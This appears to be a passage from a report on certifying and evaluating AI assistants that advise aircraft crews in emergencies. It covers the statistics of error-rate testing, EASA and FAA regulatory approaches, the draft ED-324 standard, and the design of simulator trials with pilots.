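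On this view, engineers should prevent development errors by following a strict process, not assign probabilities to them. In comments on a proposed rule, Airbus objected to treating the assignment of a DAL as a safety objective. EASA replied that for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as DAL A.

The opposing view is that fixed software can still have an error rate, because the conditions it meets vary. If one emergency in 1,000 triggers a certain mistake, the program will be wrong in 0.1% of emergencies, even though it always gives the same answer to the same input. This rate depends on both the software and its conditions of use, so moving the program to another aircraft or route network may change the rate even if the code stays the same.

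Much of the published debate is about whether anyone can measure such a rate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measurement is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He finds measurement possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. A developer who only follows a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. These positions are compatible, because a developer can measure a rate of one in a few hundred but have no way to measure one in a billion.

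The case for measuring error rates is stronger for learned models. No engineer wrote the rule that led a model to leave a standby battery on, so there is no line of code to trace back to a requirement. No one can write a complete list of requirements for "identify what is wrong with the aircraft" either. A development process can control the training data, the document search and the software around the model, but only testing can show whether the model's answers are right.

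The same model can also give different answers to the same input. Yuan and colleagues tested 876 combinations of model and task, and in 268 of them (31%) the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A developer can make a model's output more repeatable, but small differences in the cockpit data or the pilot's wording may still change the answer.

A measured error rate applies only to the model version tested and to a similar mix of emergencies. If a company replaces the model with a newer one, the old results are no longer direct evidence about the product, even if the newer model scores better on general benchmarks.

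### How many tests are enough?

An assistant that makes no errors in 20 emergencies could still have a high error rate. If its true rate is w, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − w)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit, a developer needs enough cases that an assistant exactly at the limit would get through them all no more than 5% of the time. For a limit of 1%,

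0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

so 299 cases without an error are enough and 298 are not. A handy approximation is to divide three by the error rate. For the limit of 0.17%, it gives about 1,800.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed if one error is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.17% | About 1,800 | About 2,850 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | About 470,000 |

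Before the test begins, the developer has to decide how many errors to allow. Someone who plans 299 cases, sees one error and then continues to 473 has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%. A developer who corrects the error and tests again needs new cases, since the assistant may now handle the original 299 perfectly only because the developer has seen them.

An assistant needs a true error rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is 1%, an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time. Using a longer test that allows a few errors makes a good assistant less likely to fail by chance.

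These tests measure only the assistant, so a computer could run 1,800 cases quickly without pilots taking part. The slow part is writing 1,800 different emergencies and getting qualified pilots to agree on the acceptable answers.

Measuring how often crews miss an error does require pilots. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, a thousand simulator sessions would produce only about ten errors. Researchers can instead insert wrong advice deliberately, as Skitka did with students. If 29 different crews each received one piece of wrong advice and all of them corrected it, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that crews like these miss fewer than one such error in ten. The inserted errors would have to resemble the assistant's own, since crews will catch an absurd instruction more often than a plausible one. When a developer combines this result with the test of the assistant, the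 confidence that both limits hold can fall from 95% to as low as 90%.

Published results fall short of these standards. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, gemini-3.5-flash broke a safety constraint in only one of its 219 runs, the fewest of any model. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit for its true rate would be just over 2%. GPT-5.6-sol, which succeeded most often, broke a constraint in six runs, and its upper limit is above 5%. The models were operating switches without a handbook, so these counts do not measure how often an advisory assistant would mislead a crew.

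### Why testing cannot show 10⁻⁹

By the same arithmetic, showing directly that a system meets the catastrophic target is impossible in practice. A developer would need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one simulator running day and night about 340,000 years, or a thousand simulators about 340 years. After a single failure, the developer would have to start again or accept an even longer test.

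*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, examines ways to measure software reliability without excessive testing. One is to record how failures become less frequent as engineers fix mistakes and extend the trend, but Butler and Finelli found that such models do not remove the need for excessive testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose among their outputs by vote. The reliability calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently, which Butler and Finelli regard as problematic.

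Voting among AI models has the same problem. Suppose three assistants each give wrong advice 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong in about 0.03% of emergencies. If all three shared a tenth of their errors, the figure would be about 0.12%, four times as high. Models that agree may have learned the same wrong habit. Those that Yuan and colleagues tested shared errors such as opening the cabin vents too early in an electrical fire, and on one of the 73 tasks, all 12 models failed every attempt.

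Years of safe service do not solve the problem either. Suppose an engineer begins with no opinion about a system's failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours without one is

t ÷ (t + s).

After a million hours without failure, a system would have an even chance of running another million without failure, and only a 9% chance of running another 10 million. Knowledge of the design can justify more confidence than the hours alone.

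Manufacturers support the aircraft software on which lives depend with DAL A development, backup systems and engineering judgment, without claiming to have tested it for a billion hours. An assistant's developer can also design the system so that the model itself can be less reliable. If simple conventional software rejected nine out of ten dangerous answers before the crew saw them, the model could make dangerous errors ten times as often and still meet the same limit. The software would have to use different information from the model, because a program that reads the same blocked airspeed probe will probably approve the same mistake.

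Testing a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly would take 30 million hours. Two assumptions allow 299 tests to support it instead. The first is that there is one emergency per 10,000 hours, so 299 simulated emergencies represent about 3 million hours of flying. The second is that crews catch nine errors out of ten, which accounts for the remaining factor of ten. If emergencies are ten times as common as the developer thinks, or if crews catch hardly any errors, the 299 tests support only 10⁻⁶ per hour.

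### Why related test cases count for less

The number of test cases can also overstate the evidence, because the formulas require independent cases. Ten versions of the same engine fire, with the fuel pump on or off and the fault on the left or right, provide less evidence than ten different emergencies, because an assistant that misunderstands engine fires may fail all ten versions.

GPT-5.6-sol's 72.6% success rate on AeroCopilotBench comes from 219 runs, which are repeated attempts at 73 tasks based on only 12 scenarios. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 67% to 79%, treats the runs as independent. It is probably too narrow, because the scores that Yuan and colleagues report differ widely between scenarios. The model succeeded in 97% of runs when an engine failed in flight on the Piper, but in only 8% when the engine caught fire.

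Treating the 12 scenarios as the independent units gives an interval of about 55% to 91%, which is three times as wide and roughly what 30 independent runs would give. This interval is still approximate, because there are only 12 scenarios and the researchers did not draw them at random from all possible emergencies. The average also depends on how many tasks each scenario contains. Weighting every scenario equally lowers GPT-5.6-sol's score from 72.6% to 65.6%, and neither figure accounts for how often pilots meet these emergencies.

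For groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

effective cases = n ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r],

where n is the total number of cases, k is the number in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. The correlation is 0 if the cases in a group are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. GPT-5.6-sol's results imply a correlation of very roughly 0.37.

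Suppose a developer writes 30 emergencies, makes ten versions of each and finds no errors in the 300 cases. If the cases were independent, this would show an error rate below 1%. If the correlation between results for versions of the same emergency is 0.37, the 300 cases provide as much information as about 69 independent ones, which show only that the rate is below about 4%. If all versions of an emergency always had the same result, there would be 30 independent cases, and the limit would be about 10%. A test with no errors gives no information about the correlation, so the developer would have to estimate it from other tests or assume a high value.

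Running each case several times shows whether the assistant is consistent, but not how it would handle an emergency missing from the test set. To support a limit of 0.17%, a developer would need about 1,800 independent emergencies, many more than the emergency procedures in a light aircraft's handbook. Most of the cases would therefore have to differ in the evidence the assistant receives, such as a failed sensor, a second fault or a misleading report from the crew.

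When an assistant only has to find the right checklist, a developer can test every procedure in the handbook, with every alert that should lead to it, because the number of procedures is limited. This will reveal the mistake if the assistant always opens the wrong checklist for one fault. A random sample of 299 emergencies could easily miss that mistake if the fault is rare. No complete list exists of the problems an assistant might have to diagnose, so a developer can only estimate the error rate for diagnosis from the emergencies that someone thought to test.

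## What regulators accept now

Neither EASA nor the FAA has final rules for learned models in the cockpit. EASA is writing general rules first, while the FAA deals with one application at a time. In late 2026, neither had an established way to certify an LLM that advises crews in emergencies, although the FAA had agreed on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes.

### EASA's levels of AI

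EASA sorts AI systems by how much they decide and do for themselves. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) describes levels 0 to 3. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article about the proposed rules, gives the sublevels. The emergency examples below are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Emergency example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting fault data in the background |
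| 1A | Assists a person | Displaying the checklist the crew asks for |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Naming the likely fault or recommending an airport |
| 2A | Cooperates, carrying out a set task under human oversight | Working through an engine shutdown that the pilot can stop |
| 2B | Collaborates, sharing tasks and some authority | Managing a failure while the pilot flies |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Diverting by itself unless someone intervenes |
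| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Landing after the only pilot has collapsed |

An assistant that only advises belongs at Level 1, but the boundary with Level 2 is less clear. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, guidance published in March 2024 ahead of formal rules, describes an experimental Boeing system that listens to taxi instructions, plans a route and steers the aircraft along it once the crew confirms. EASA puts this system at Level 2A because it controls the aircraft. The system also reads instructions back to the controller without the pilot's approval, which is closer to 2B, but EASA classifies a system by the level it most resembles. An advisory assistant that did one small thing by itself, such as notifying controllers of an emergency, might therefore stay at Level 1.

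An assistant at a low level can still pose a high risk. A Level 1B assistant could identify the wrong engine as faulty, and the crew could lose the aircraft by following its advice. EASA told Halldale that it treats the effect on safety as a criterion separate from the level, as it does for conventional systems.

### Proxima, an imaginary co-pilot

Issue 02 also describes Proxima, an assistant that would handle emergencies. A task force of EASA's scientific committee invented it because industry had no convincing Level 2 example. Proxima is a virtual co-pilot for a large airliner with a single pilot. It would identify and manage failures, enter navigation data, talk to controllers and lower the landing gear. It would also watch the pilot through cameras and sensors for signs of overload or incapacitation.

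In EASA's scenario, the aircraft is descending towards Frankfurt when a failure disconnects the autopilot. The pilot decides to continue and fly the approach by hand. Proxima, the AI assistant, monitors the aircraft and the pilot, and depending on what it detects, it can start a conversation, operate systems or call the controller. It also checks for differences between its own data and what the pilot can see on the displays. That would have been valuable on Air France 447, where the displays never identified the fault.

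The description of Proxima gives no error rate, response time or severity class. One of the stated benefits, helping the pilot confirm a radio frequency when the audio is poor, seems to belong to another example in the same document. Proxima therefore illustrates what EASA means by Level 2B, but it doesn't show how a developer could get such a system approved. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

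### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which cover Levels 1 and 2, on November 10, 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not published its responses, according to Ryan. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, on June 3, 2026. EASA (2026) asked for comments by August 12, and in early December EASA still listed the issue as "proposed".

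Under these proposals, a developer must first define the operational domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For an emergency assistant, this would include the aircraft type, the equipment fitted, the phases of flight and the kinds of failure. The data used to train and test the model must represent those conditions.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method that EASA suggests for checking coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers divide the range of each parameter into intervals, which splits the domain into small boxes, then check how much data falls into each box and whether the model is stable there. With ten intervals per parameter, three parameters produce 1,000 boxes and eight produce 100 million. Emergencies add many more combinations, since 30 fault messages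 that can each be on or off have more than a billion. Most of those will never occur, but a developer would have to justify leaving them out, and the crew of Qantas 32 faced one that few people would have thought to include.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA sets objectives but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. It also finds little guidance on turning assumptions about an operation into requirements for a neural network.

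### Performance without a fixed number

EASA leaves developers to set performance figures for their own systems. They must define measurable indicators, test the model on independent data and watch for deterioration in service. EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask whether a model performs its function "at an appropriate level of performance", but gives no figure for accuracy or response time. This makes sense because the rules cover everything from runway cameras to maintenance planning, and no single percentage would suit them all. But the developer and the regulator would still have to make the hardest decision, setting a limit for each application, much as the previous section did for wrong advice.

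EASA does want developers to put a number on generalization, which is how well a model performs on cases it has not seen before. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that the guidance calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds". A bound of this kind is a guarantee that the true error rate is no more than a certain amount above the measured one. In a simple version, which holds with 95% confidence for n independent test cases that the developer did not use to build the model,

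true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3 ÷ 2n).

With 1,800 cases, the added margin is 2.9 percentage points, so an assistant that was wrong in 1% of the test cases could be wrong in up to 3.9% of similar emergencies. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million cases. Other formulas require far fewer cases when the assistant makes almost no errors in the test, as in the earlier example of 299 cases.

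Testing alone will probably not be enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can prove a model correct for every possible input. Researchers have therefore looked for mathematical proofs. In one early success, a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of neural networks made for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Those networks take a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so researchers can state exactly what must be true for a range of inputs. It is much harder to state, let alone prove, such a property for an assistant that reads free text.

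### Explanations and the people using the system

EASA wants two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need enough information about the model to find the cause of a fault, and the system must record data for them. Pilots need to understand a particular answer well enough to use it. Under EASA's definition, explanations must be understandable, reliable and relevant, and must come with "appropriate timing", but the definition gives no time limit in seconds. A long explanation could fail this requirement for a crew with half a minute to decide, even if it were entirely true.

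EASA also does not consider a system safe just because a pilot makes the final decision. Its conference paper says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and warns that people may trust a system too much or too little. It suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

The same paper sets out a principle for AI tools that aviation organizations use on the ground. A tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output, but may not if someone fully and independently verifies that output. A crew could verify an assistant's answer by opening the handbook and confirming every step. In an emergency, though, they are more likely to glance at the answer, find it plausible and rely on it.

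### Where language models fit

NPA 2025-07 covers models that learn from data, including supervised learning (from examples labeled with the right answer) and unsupervised learning (from unlabeled data). It leaves generative systems, including LLMs, for later. Issue 02 classes LLMs as "hybrid AI" and postpones that category to a later issue. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 lists reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) as additions, but not LLMs. However, it also says the issue completes the technical scope planned in EASA's AI roadmap, which includes LLMs. Issue 03 will be guidance rather than a rule, whatever its final version says about LLMs.

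Two other restrictions would affect LLMs. EASA told Halldale that models may not keep learning in service, and that developers must introduce each update through a controlled and documented process. An assistant that sent its questions to a commercial model over the internet, as LeRAAT did, could comply only if the provider guaranteed never to change the version without notice. EASA also intends to restrict AI to less critical functions at first.

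A developer could avoid some of these problems by giving the model a narrower job. A small network could be trained on labeled examples (supervised learning) to match alerts with one of the handbook's checklists, and the crew would see the approved text unchanged. This would fit the current proposals much better than an LLM that writes its own advice, but the network could not discuss an unforeseen combination of failures with the crew.

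### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety regulation so that new aviation rules on AI take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, data, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use, but it does not set a threshold either.

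The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to AI that serves as a "safety component", a term lawmakers have been revising. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the AI Act and the aviation regulation. Under the amending text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An emergency assistant seems to meet both tests, so describing it as only a source of information probably wouldn't exempt its developer from the requirements.

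### The FAA's approach and the Collins case

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, but it contains principles rather than detailed certification rules. The FAA advises developers to use existing processes where they work and to start with less critical functions. It will approve "learned" models, which no longer change once in service, before "learning" ones. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it.

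When a design raises a question that existing rules do not answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Conventional software could already calculate this altitude, but the calculation was computationally demanding, so Collins replaced that software with a compact neural network. Collins chose this function as a low-risk trial. It was classified DAL D because it only advises a pilot who remains in control.

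Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and how Collins had collected them, the training procedure, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The network was only one part of a larger piece of software, but it received no easier treatment for that reason.

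The Collins case shows that a learned model can pass through existing certification processes, but it is a weak precedent for emergency advice. Engineers can compare the network's answer with the conventional calculation for as many flights as they like, while no existing program gives the correct diagnosis for every set of alerts. A poor cruising altitude usually wastes fuel, and the crew has plenty of time to question it. A developer who cited Collins in support of an emergency assistant would still have to explain where the right answers came from and what happens when the model is wrong.

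### Evidence about the model or about its development

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects developers to write requirements for each one and then show that the finished system meets them. The right-hand column lists possible measures for an emergency assistant, but these measures do not come from the FAA.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible measure |
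|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Share of test emergencies with the right checklist |
| Behavior | What the model does inside and outside its intended conditions | Whether it abstains when the aircraft is of another type |
| Expected error | How far wrong it is likely to be in use | Upper limit on the rate of wrong diagnoses |
| Level of confidence | How good an output is, in statistical terms | Calibration on rare faults |
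| Sensitivity | How much a small change in the input alters the output | Whether rewording a question changes the checklist |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Share of possible alerts that appear in the data |

The European regulator, EASA, puts more weight on how the developer made the model. In conventional development, engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests, a sequence usually drawn as a V. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and checking what it has learned, which makes a W. Developers must be able to trace a finished model back to the data and training run that produced it.

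Regulators on both sides agree that the old process is inadequate for neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of a program, but every input to a neural network activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

The two regulators differ in emphasis. EASA also asks for measured performance and limits on error, and Collins had to describe its training data to the FAA. But the emphasis could matter a great deal for an assistant built on a commercial LLM. Its developer probably could not document how another company had selected the training text, so it would struggle to meet a standard based on process. It could at least test the finished model's precision and sensitivity. Data completeness would be a problem under either regulator, because nobody can list everything a pilot might say.

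The FAA is also funding research on other ways to argue that a system is safe. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply a method called Overarching Properties to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. The developer argues that the intended behavior is the right one, that the system achieves it, and that nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm. These arguments replace a fixed list of tasks. The third would be the hardest to make for an LLM, which can do many things outside its intended behavior.

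### A joint standard that is running late

Developers would prefer to meet one standard in both Europe and the United States, as they do for ordinary software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, Europe's EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International, has been working on one for machine learning since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target date of December 31. Guidance on applying it to particular uses is due in June 2027.

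The first edition of the standard covers only supervised models that do not change in service, and only up to DAL C, so developers cannot use it for a function that a safety assessment puts at DAL A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on initial guidance for those two levels, and they quote an EASA statement that the agency will initially refuse AI components at either level. EASA's description of NPA 2025-07 still includes an initial limit on criticality, and there is no sign that the agency has started accepting AI components at DAL A or B.

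Whether the standard could cover an emergency assistant therefore depends on how severe the effects of wrong advice could be. If they could be hazardous, as the previous section assumed, the level is usually B and the standard does not apply. If they could be major at worst, the level is C and a supervised model might qualify. Conventional software that catches bad answers could strengthen the case, but EASA does not lower the level just because the model is part of a larger system.

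The standard also leaves out human factors, which a separate report will address. EUROCAE lists that report as a draft too. Following the finished standard completely would therefore not show how often crews notice the assistant's mistakes.

According to the committee's slides, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but safety in machine learning also means meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. The two statements are consistent if the requirement itself allows for errors. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would then be "correct" if its requirement permitted 1%, and how much that label meant would depend on who chose the figure and why.

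EASA and the FAA want to coordinate. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the agencies' leaders plan to review certification routes and flight-deck automation regularly. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that without a common process, duplicated work could make AI too expensive to certify. Their employers have an interest in the outcome, but the cost is real and would fall hardest on small companies making equipment for light aircraft.

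### The tablet route

An assistant can also run on a tablet in the cockpit, without certification as part of the aircraft. Pilots already use tablets for charts, manuals and performance calculations. Regulators call such a device an electronic flight bag (EFB) and divide its applications into two types. Under EU rules, a type A application has no effect on safety if it malfunctions or a pilot misuses it. A type B application has at most a minor effect, and it must not replace or duplicate a system that the rules require. The FAA uses a similar division.

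An EU airline needs its authority's approval to use type B applications. The airline has to assess the risks, evaluate how pilots will use the software, and provide procedures and training. The approval covers how the airline uses the application and does not require the developer to follow the assurance process for aircraft software.

A program that displays or searches the approved handbook fits these limits fairly well, but one that diagnoses failures and recommends actions does not if wrong advice could lead a crew to shut down the wrong engine. The experiments on automation bias described earlier count against the argument a developer might make that the effect of wrong advice is minor because the certified displays and the handbook are still available.

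An assistant on a tablet also has limited access to information. The tablet is not part of the certified aircraft, but a fixed mount, a power supply or a connection to the aircraft's data usually requires airworthiness approval. Without a data connection, the assistant has only the tablet's own sensor readings and what the pilot tells it. It can't respond to an alert by itself, and if the pilot has misunderstood the problem, the assistant will receive the same mistaken account.

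These controls are much weaker in private flying. The owner of a light aircraft generally needs no approval to use a tablet application and can ask a general-purpose chatbot for help in an emergency. Pilots who fly alone with paper handbooks may have the most to gain from an assistant, but they are also the most likely to use one that no regulator has examined.

### Pilots' objections and the case for gradual approval

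The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, accepts AI that supports pilots but wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It told Halldale that regulators should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It considers "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, unsuitable for aircraft, and it wants AI to meet the same standards as other equipment. It also warns that a system used outside its operational domain may invent an answer without alerting the pilot.

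The objection to operational authority applies mainly to Level 2 and above, so it would not rule out an assistant that only advises. The objection to black boxes would exclude current LLMs altogether, because nobody can trace their answers step by step through the model. Kairós Aeroespacial says that its FOR-DEC AI makes its reasoning traceable to the crew. Written reasons can help pilots check a recommendation, but they do not prove that the model reached it that way. Quoting the approved checklist and showing the evidence for each diagnosis, as suggested earlier, would partly meet the black-box objection.

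The demand for equal standards could mean an equal level of safety, which EASA and the FAA both agree with. It could also mean the same process, but no neural network could comply with that, because existing software standards call for engineers to trace code back to written requirements.

Industry replies that regulators should judge a function by what it does. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford describes the Collins project and says engineers verify a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety". Supporters of this view want to start with small functions and let regulators learn from real examples. EASA is also open to this approach. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes its support for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

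A strong practical argument for gradual approval is that regulators cannot write good rules for systems they have never examined. Low-risk projects can show whether developers manage data properly, control updates and report problems, but they provide little evidence about rare emergencies. A system that advises on cruise altitude could work perfectly for ten years without showing whether an LLM can recognize unreliable airspeed, or whether a frightened crew would notice a wrong answer. A developer moving from routine to emergency advice would need new tests of both abilities.

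## How to design and report an evaluation

No single test can measure an assistant's errors, the crew's response to them and the conditions of real flight. A developer therefore has to gather evidence in stages, starting where mistakes do no harm. The sequence below is a proposal, not a regulator's requirement.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded or simulated cases | How often the assistant is wrong, abstains or answers late | What crews do with the advice |
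| Crews in a simulator | Whether crews do better with the assistant and catch its errors | How it copes with real aircraft data |
| Silent running in flight | False alarms, missing data and delays on normal flights | Most emergencies, which are too rare |
| Limited use with monitoring | How crews use the assistant in daily work | Rare errors, until the fleet has flown for years |

In silent running, the assistant receives live data and records the advice it would have given, without showing it to the crew. Fifty airliners flying 3,000 hours each per year would produce 150,000 hours of records annually. At the illustrative rates used earlier, these would contain about 15 emergencies and 150 false alarms, so silent running measures false alarms much better than emergency advice. It also cannot test how the assistant answers pilots' questions, because the crew doesn't interact with it.

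Limited use should begin with tasks where a wrong answer would have only a minor effect, such as finding the handbook page for a cabin-temperature fault in cruise.

Testing how crews use the assistant can overlap with testing its accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a medical review, recommends documenting how clinicians act on or override a model's advice without waiting for proof that the model is accurate. The same applies in a cockpit. If a few crews in an early simulator session find the advice too long to use, the developer will have to shorten it, and accuracy tests of the longer version will be out of date.

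### The Stanford and US Air Force test

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tried an iPad assistant that searches documents for relevant information, both on the ground and in the air. Researchers at Stanford used a full-motion simulator for rare or cascading failures that would be too dangerous to create in flight. Then 24 pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two specially written scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it, according to Stanford's article on the tests.

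The published accounts do not describe the two scenarios or give any results. In January 2026, FlightGlobal and Stanford both reported that the researchers were still analyzing the data and planned a paper. No paper seems to have appeared by early December.

In the Learjet flights, the pilots saw the advice and could act on it, so these were not silent-running tests. The flights are mainly useful for showing how people use an assistant amid the noise, motion and duties of a real cockpit. One member of the test team said the flights helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure.

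Comparing each pilot's two flights removes the effect of differences in skill between pilots. But nobody can be surprised by the same emergency twice, so the researchers need a different scenario for each flight, and one may be easier than the other. Pilots may also do better on the second flight because they have had practice. The usual remedy is to vary both the order and the pairing of scenario with assistant, which gives four combinations with six pilots in each. Stanford's article does not say whether the team did this.

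Twenty-four pilots are also too few to show a moderate improvement in success. Suppose pilots handle 80% of emergencies without the assistant and 90% with it, and that their results on the two flights are independent. On average, about four of the 24 would succeed only with the assistant and two only without it. The standard test for paired results uses only the pilots whose result changed. Even if all the changes are in the same direction, it needs at least six to reach the conventional significance level. Workload scores can show a difference with fewer pilots because they record more than a pass or a fail.

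Test pilots are also unusual users. Private pilots, whom Schlichting and colleagues expected to benefit most, typically have less training and may be worse at spotting an assistant's mistakes.

### A simulator trial with four groups

The following trial is for an aircraft whose crews now use a paper handbook. If the crews already have an electronic checklist, the first two groups become one.

| Group | What the crew has | What the group measures |
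|---|---|---|
| Present tools | The handbook and the aircraft's own alerts | The unaided baseline |
| Electronic checklist | The same, with the checklists on a screen | Whether a simpler tool would help as much |
| Assistant | The assistant as the developer would sell it | Performance with its normal mixture of good and bad advice |
| Planted errors | The same assistant, made to give wrong advice in one run | How often crews recover from bad advice |

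After crews have enrolled, a computer should assign them to groups at random so that recruiters cannot steer stronger crews into the group that uses the assistant. The computer can also balance the groups by flying experience.

The pilots should resemble the intended users in age, experience and the aircraft they fly, but volunteers often do not. The 23 pilots in the LISA study (Arnold and colleagues) were almost 50 years old on average, compared with about 43 for US pilots in general, and airline pilots were underrepresented.

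All four groups need equal training time, or the trial will partly measure practice. Arnold and colleagues gave their pilots ten minutes to get used to the simulator, in a Cessna 172 rather than the Beech G36 they flew in the test. A better plan is to let each crew practice with its own tools until it can complete two routine emergencies without help. Crews with the assistant should receive exactly the warnings about its errors that customers would receive.

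The scenarios should be unfamiliar, since crews respond much less consistently to events they have not rehearsed. A team independent of the developer should write them and keep them secret. Some should have a clear checklist, some should have none, and some should include misleading instrument readings. Crews should also fly normal flights, which reveal false alarms and keep crews from expecting a failure every time.

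Before the formal runs of AeroCopilotBench, Yuan and colleagues checked their tasks for flaws using a language model they did not later evaluate, and they froze the tasks and scoring rules. A simulator trial can take similar precautions by rehearsing the scenarios with crews who will not be evaluated.

### Keeping expectations out of the results

Pilots will notice whether they have an assistant, but they don't need to know which tool the researchers hope will perform best. Arnold and colleagues told all their participants that they would evaluate one of two systems. In this trial, the researchers could truthfully tell crews that the study compares several cockpit tools. Crews in the last two groups should not know which group they are in.

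Assessors who know that a crew had the assistant may judge its decisions more kindly. They should therefore work from flight data, switch positions and transcripts after someone else has removed every reference to the assistant. Two assessors can score each run separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Existing examination schemes are a good starting point. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes tests of two AI agents under a training college's scheme. Each agent completed three 30-minute assessment runs, and a separate assessor moderated the results.

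### What to measure

The two main measures are whether the outcome is safe and whether the crew takes the correct actions in time. Before the trial, qualified pilots would agree for each scenario on what counts as safe, which few actions are critical, which alternatives are acceptable, and the deadline for each action. A run succeeds only if the crew meets both standards, because a crew could reach a safe outcome by luck, or follow the checklist and then lose control. The researchers should also publish the two results separately, in case the assistant improves one and worsens the other.

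Two further measures of how crews treat the advice are the share of wrong advice they correct and the share of good advice they reject. Neither is useful alone, because a crew that ignored the assistant completely would never follow its errors but would also gain nothing from it.

These figures are more informative than pilots' ratings of the assistant. One pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, gave LISA the lowest possible rating and blamed it for failing to prevent the accidents. In the control group, some of the higher ratings for the language model came from pilots who had hardly used it or did not want to offend the researchers.

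An evaluation should measure workload separately. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, people also choose which scale matters more in each pair, and their choices determine the scales' weights. The "raw" version skips this step and weights all six equally. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) used the raw version with four military image analysts to record the workload of writing a report by hand, as a baseline for later comparison with AI help.

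Researchers should report each of the six workload scales separately, because an average can hide a problem. If an assistant lowers mental demand by 20 points and raises frustration by 20, the raw average does not change. Researchers should also compare workload with performance, because a crew that fails to notice an emergency may truthfully report low workload.

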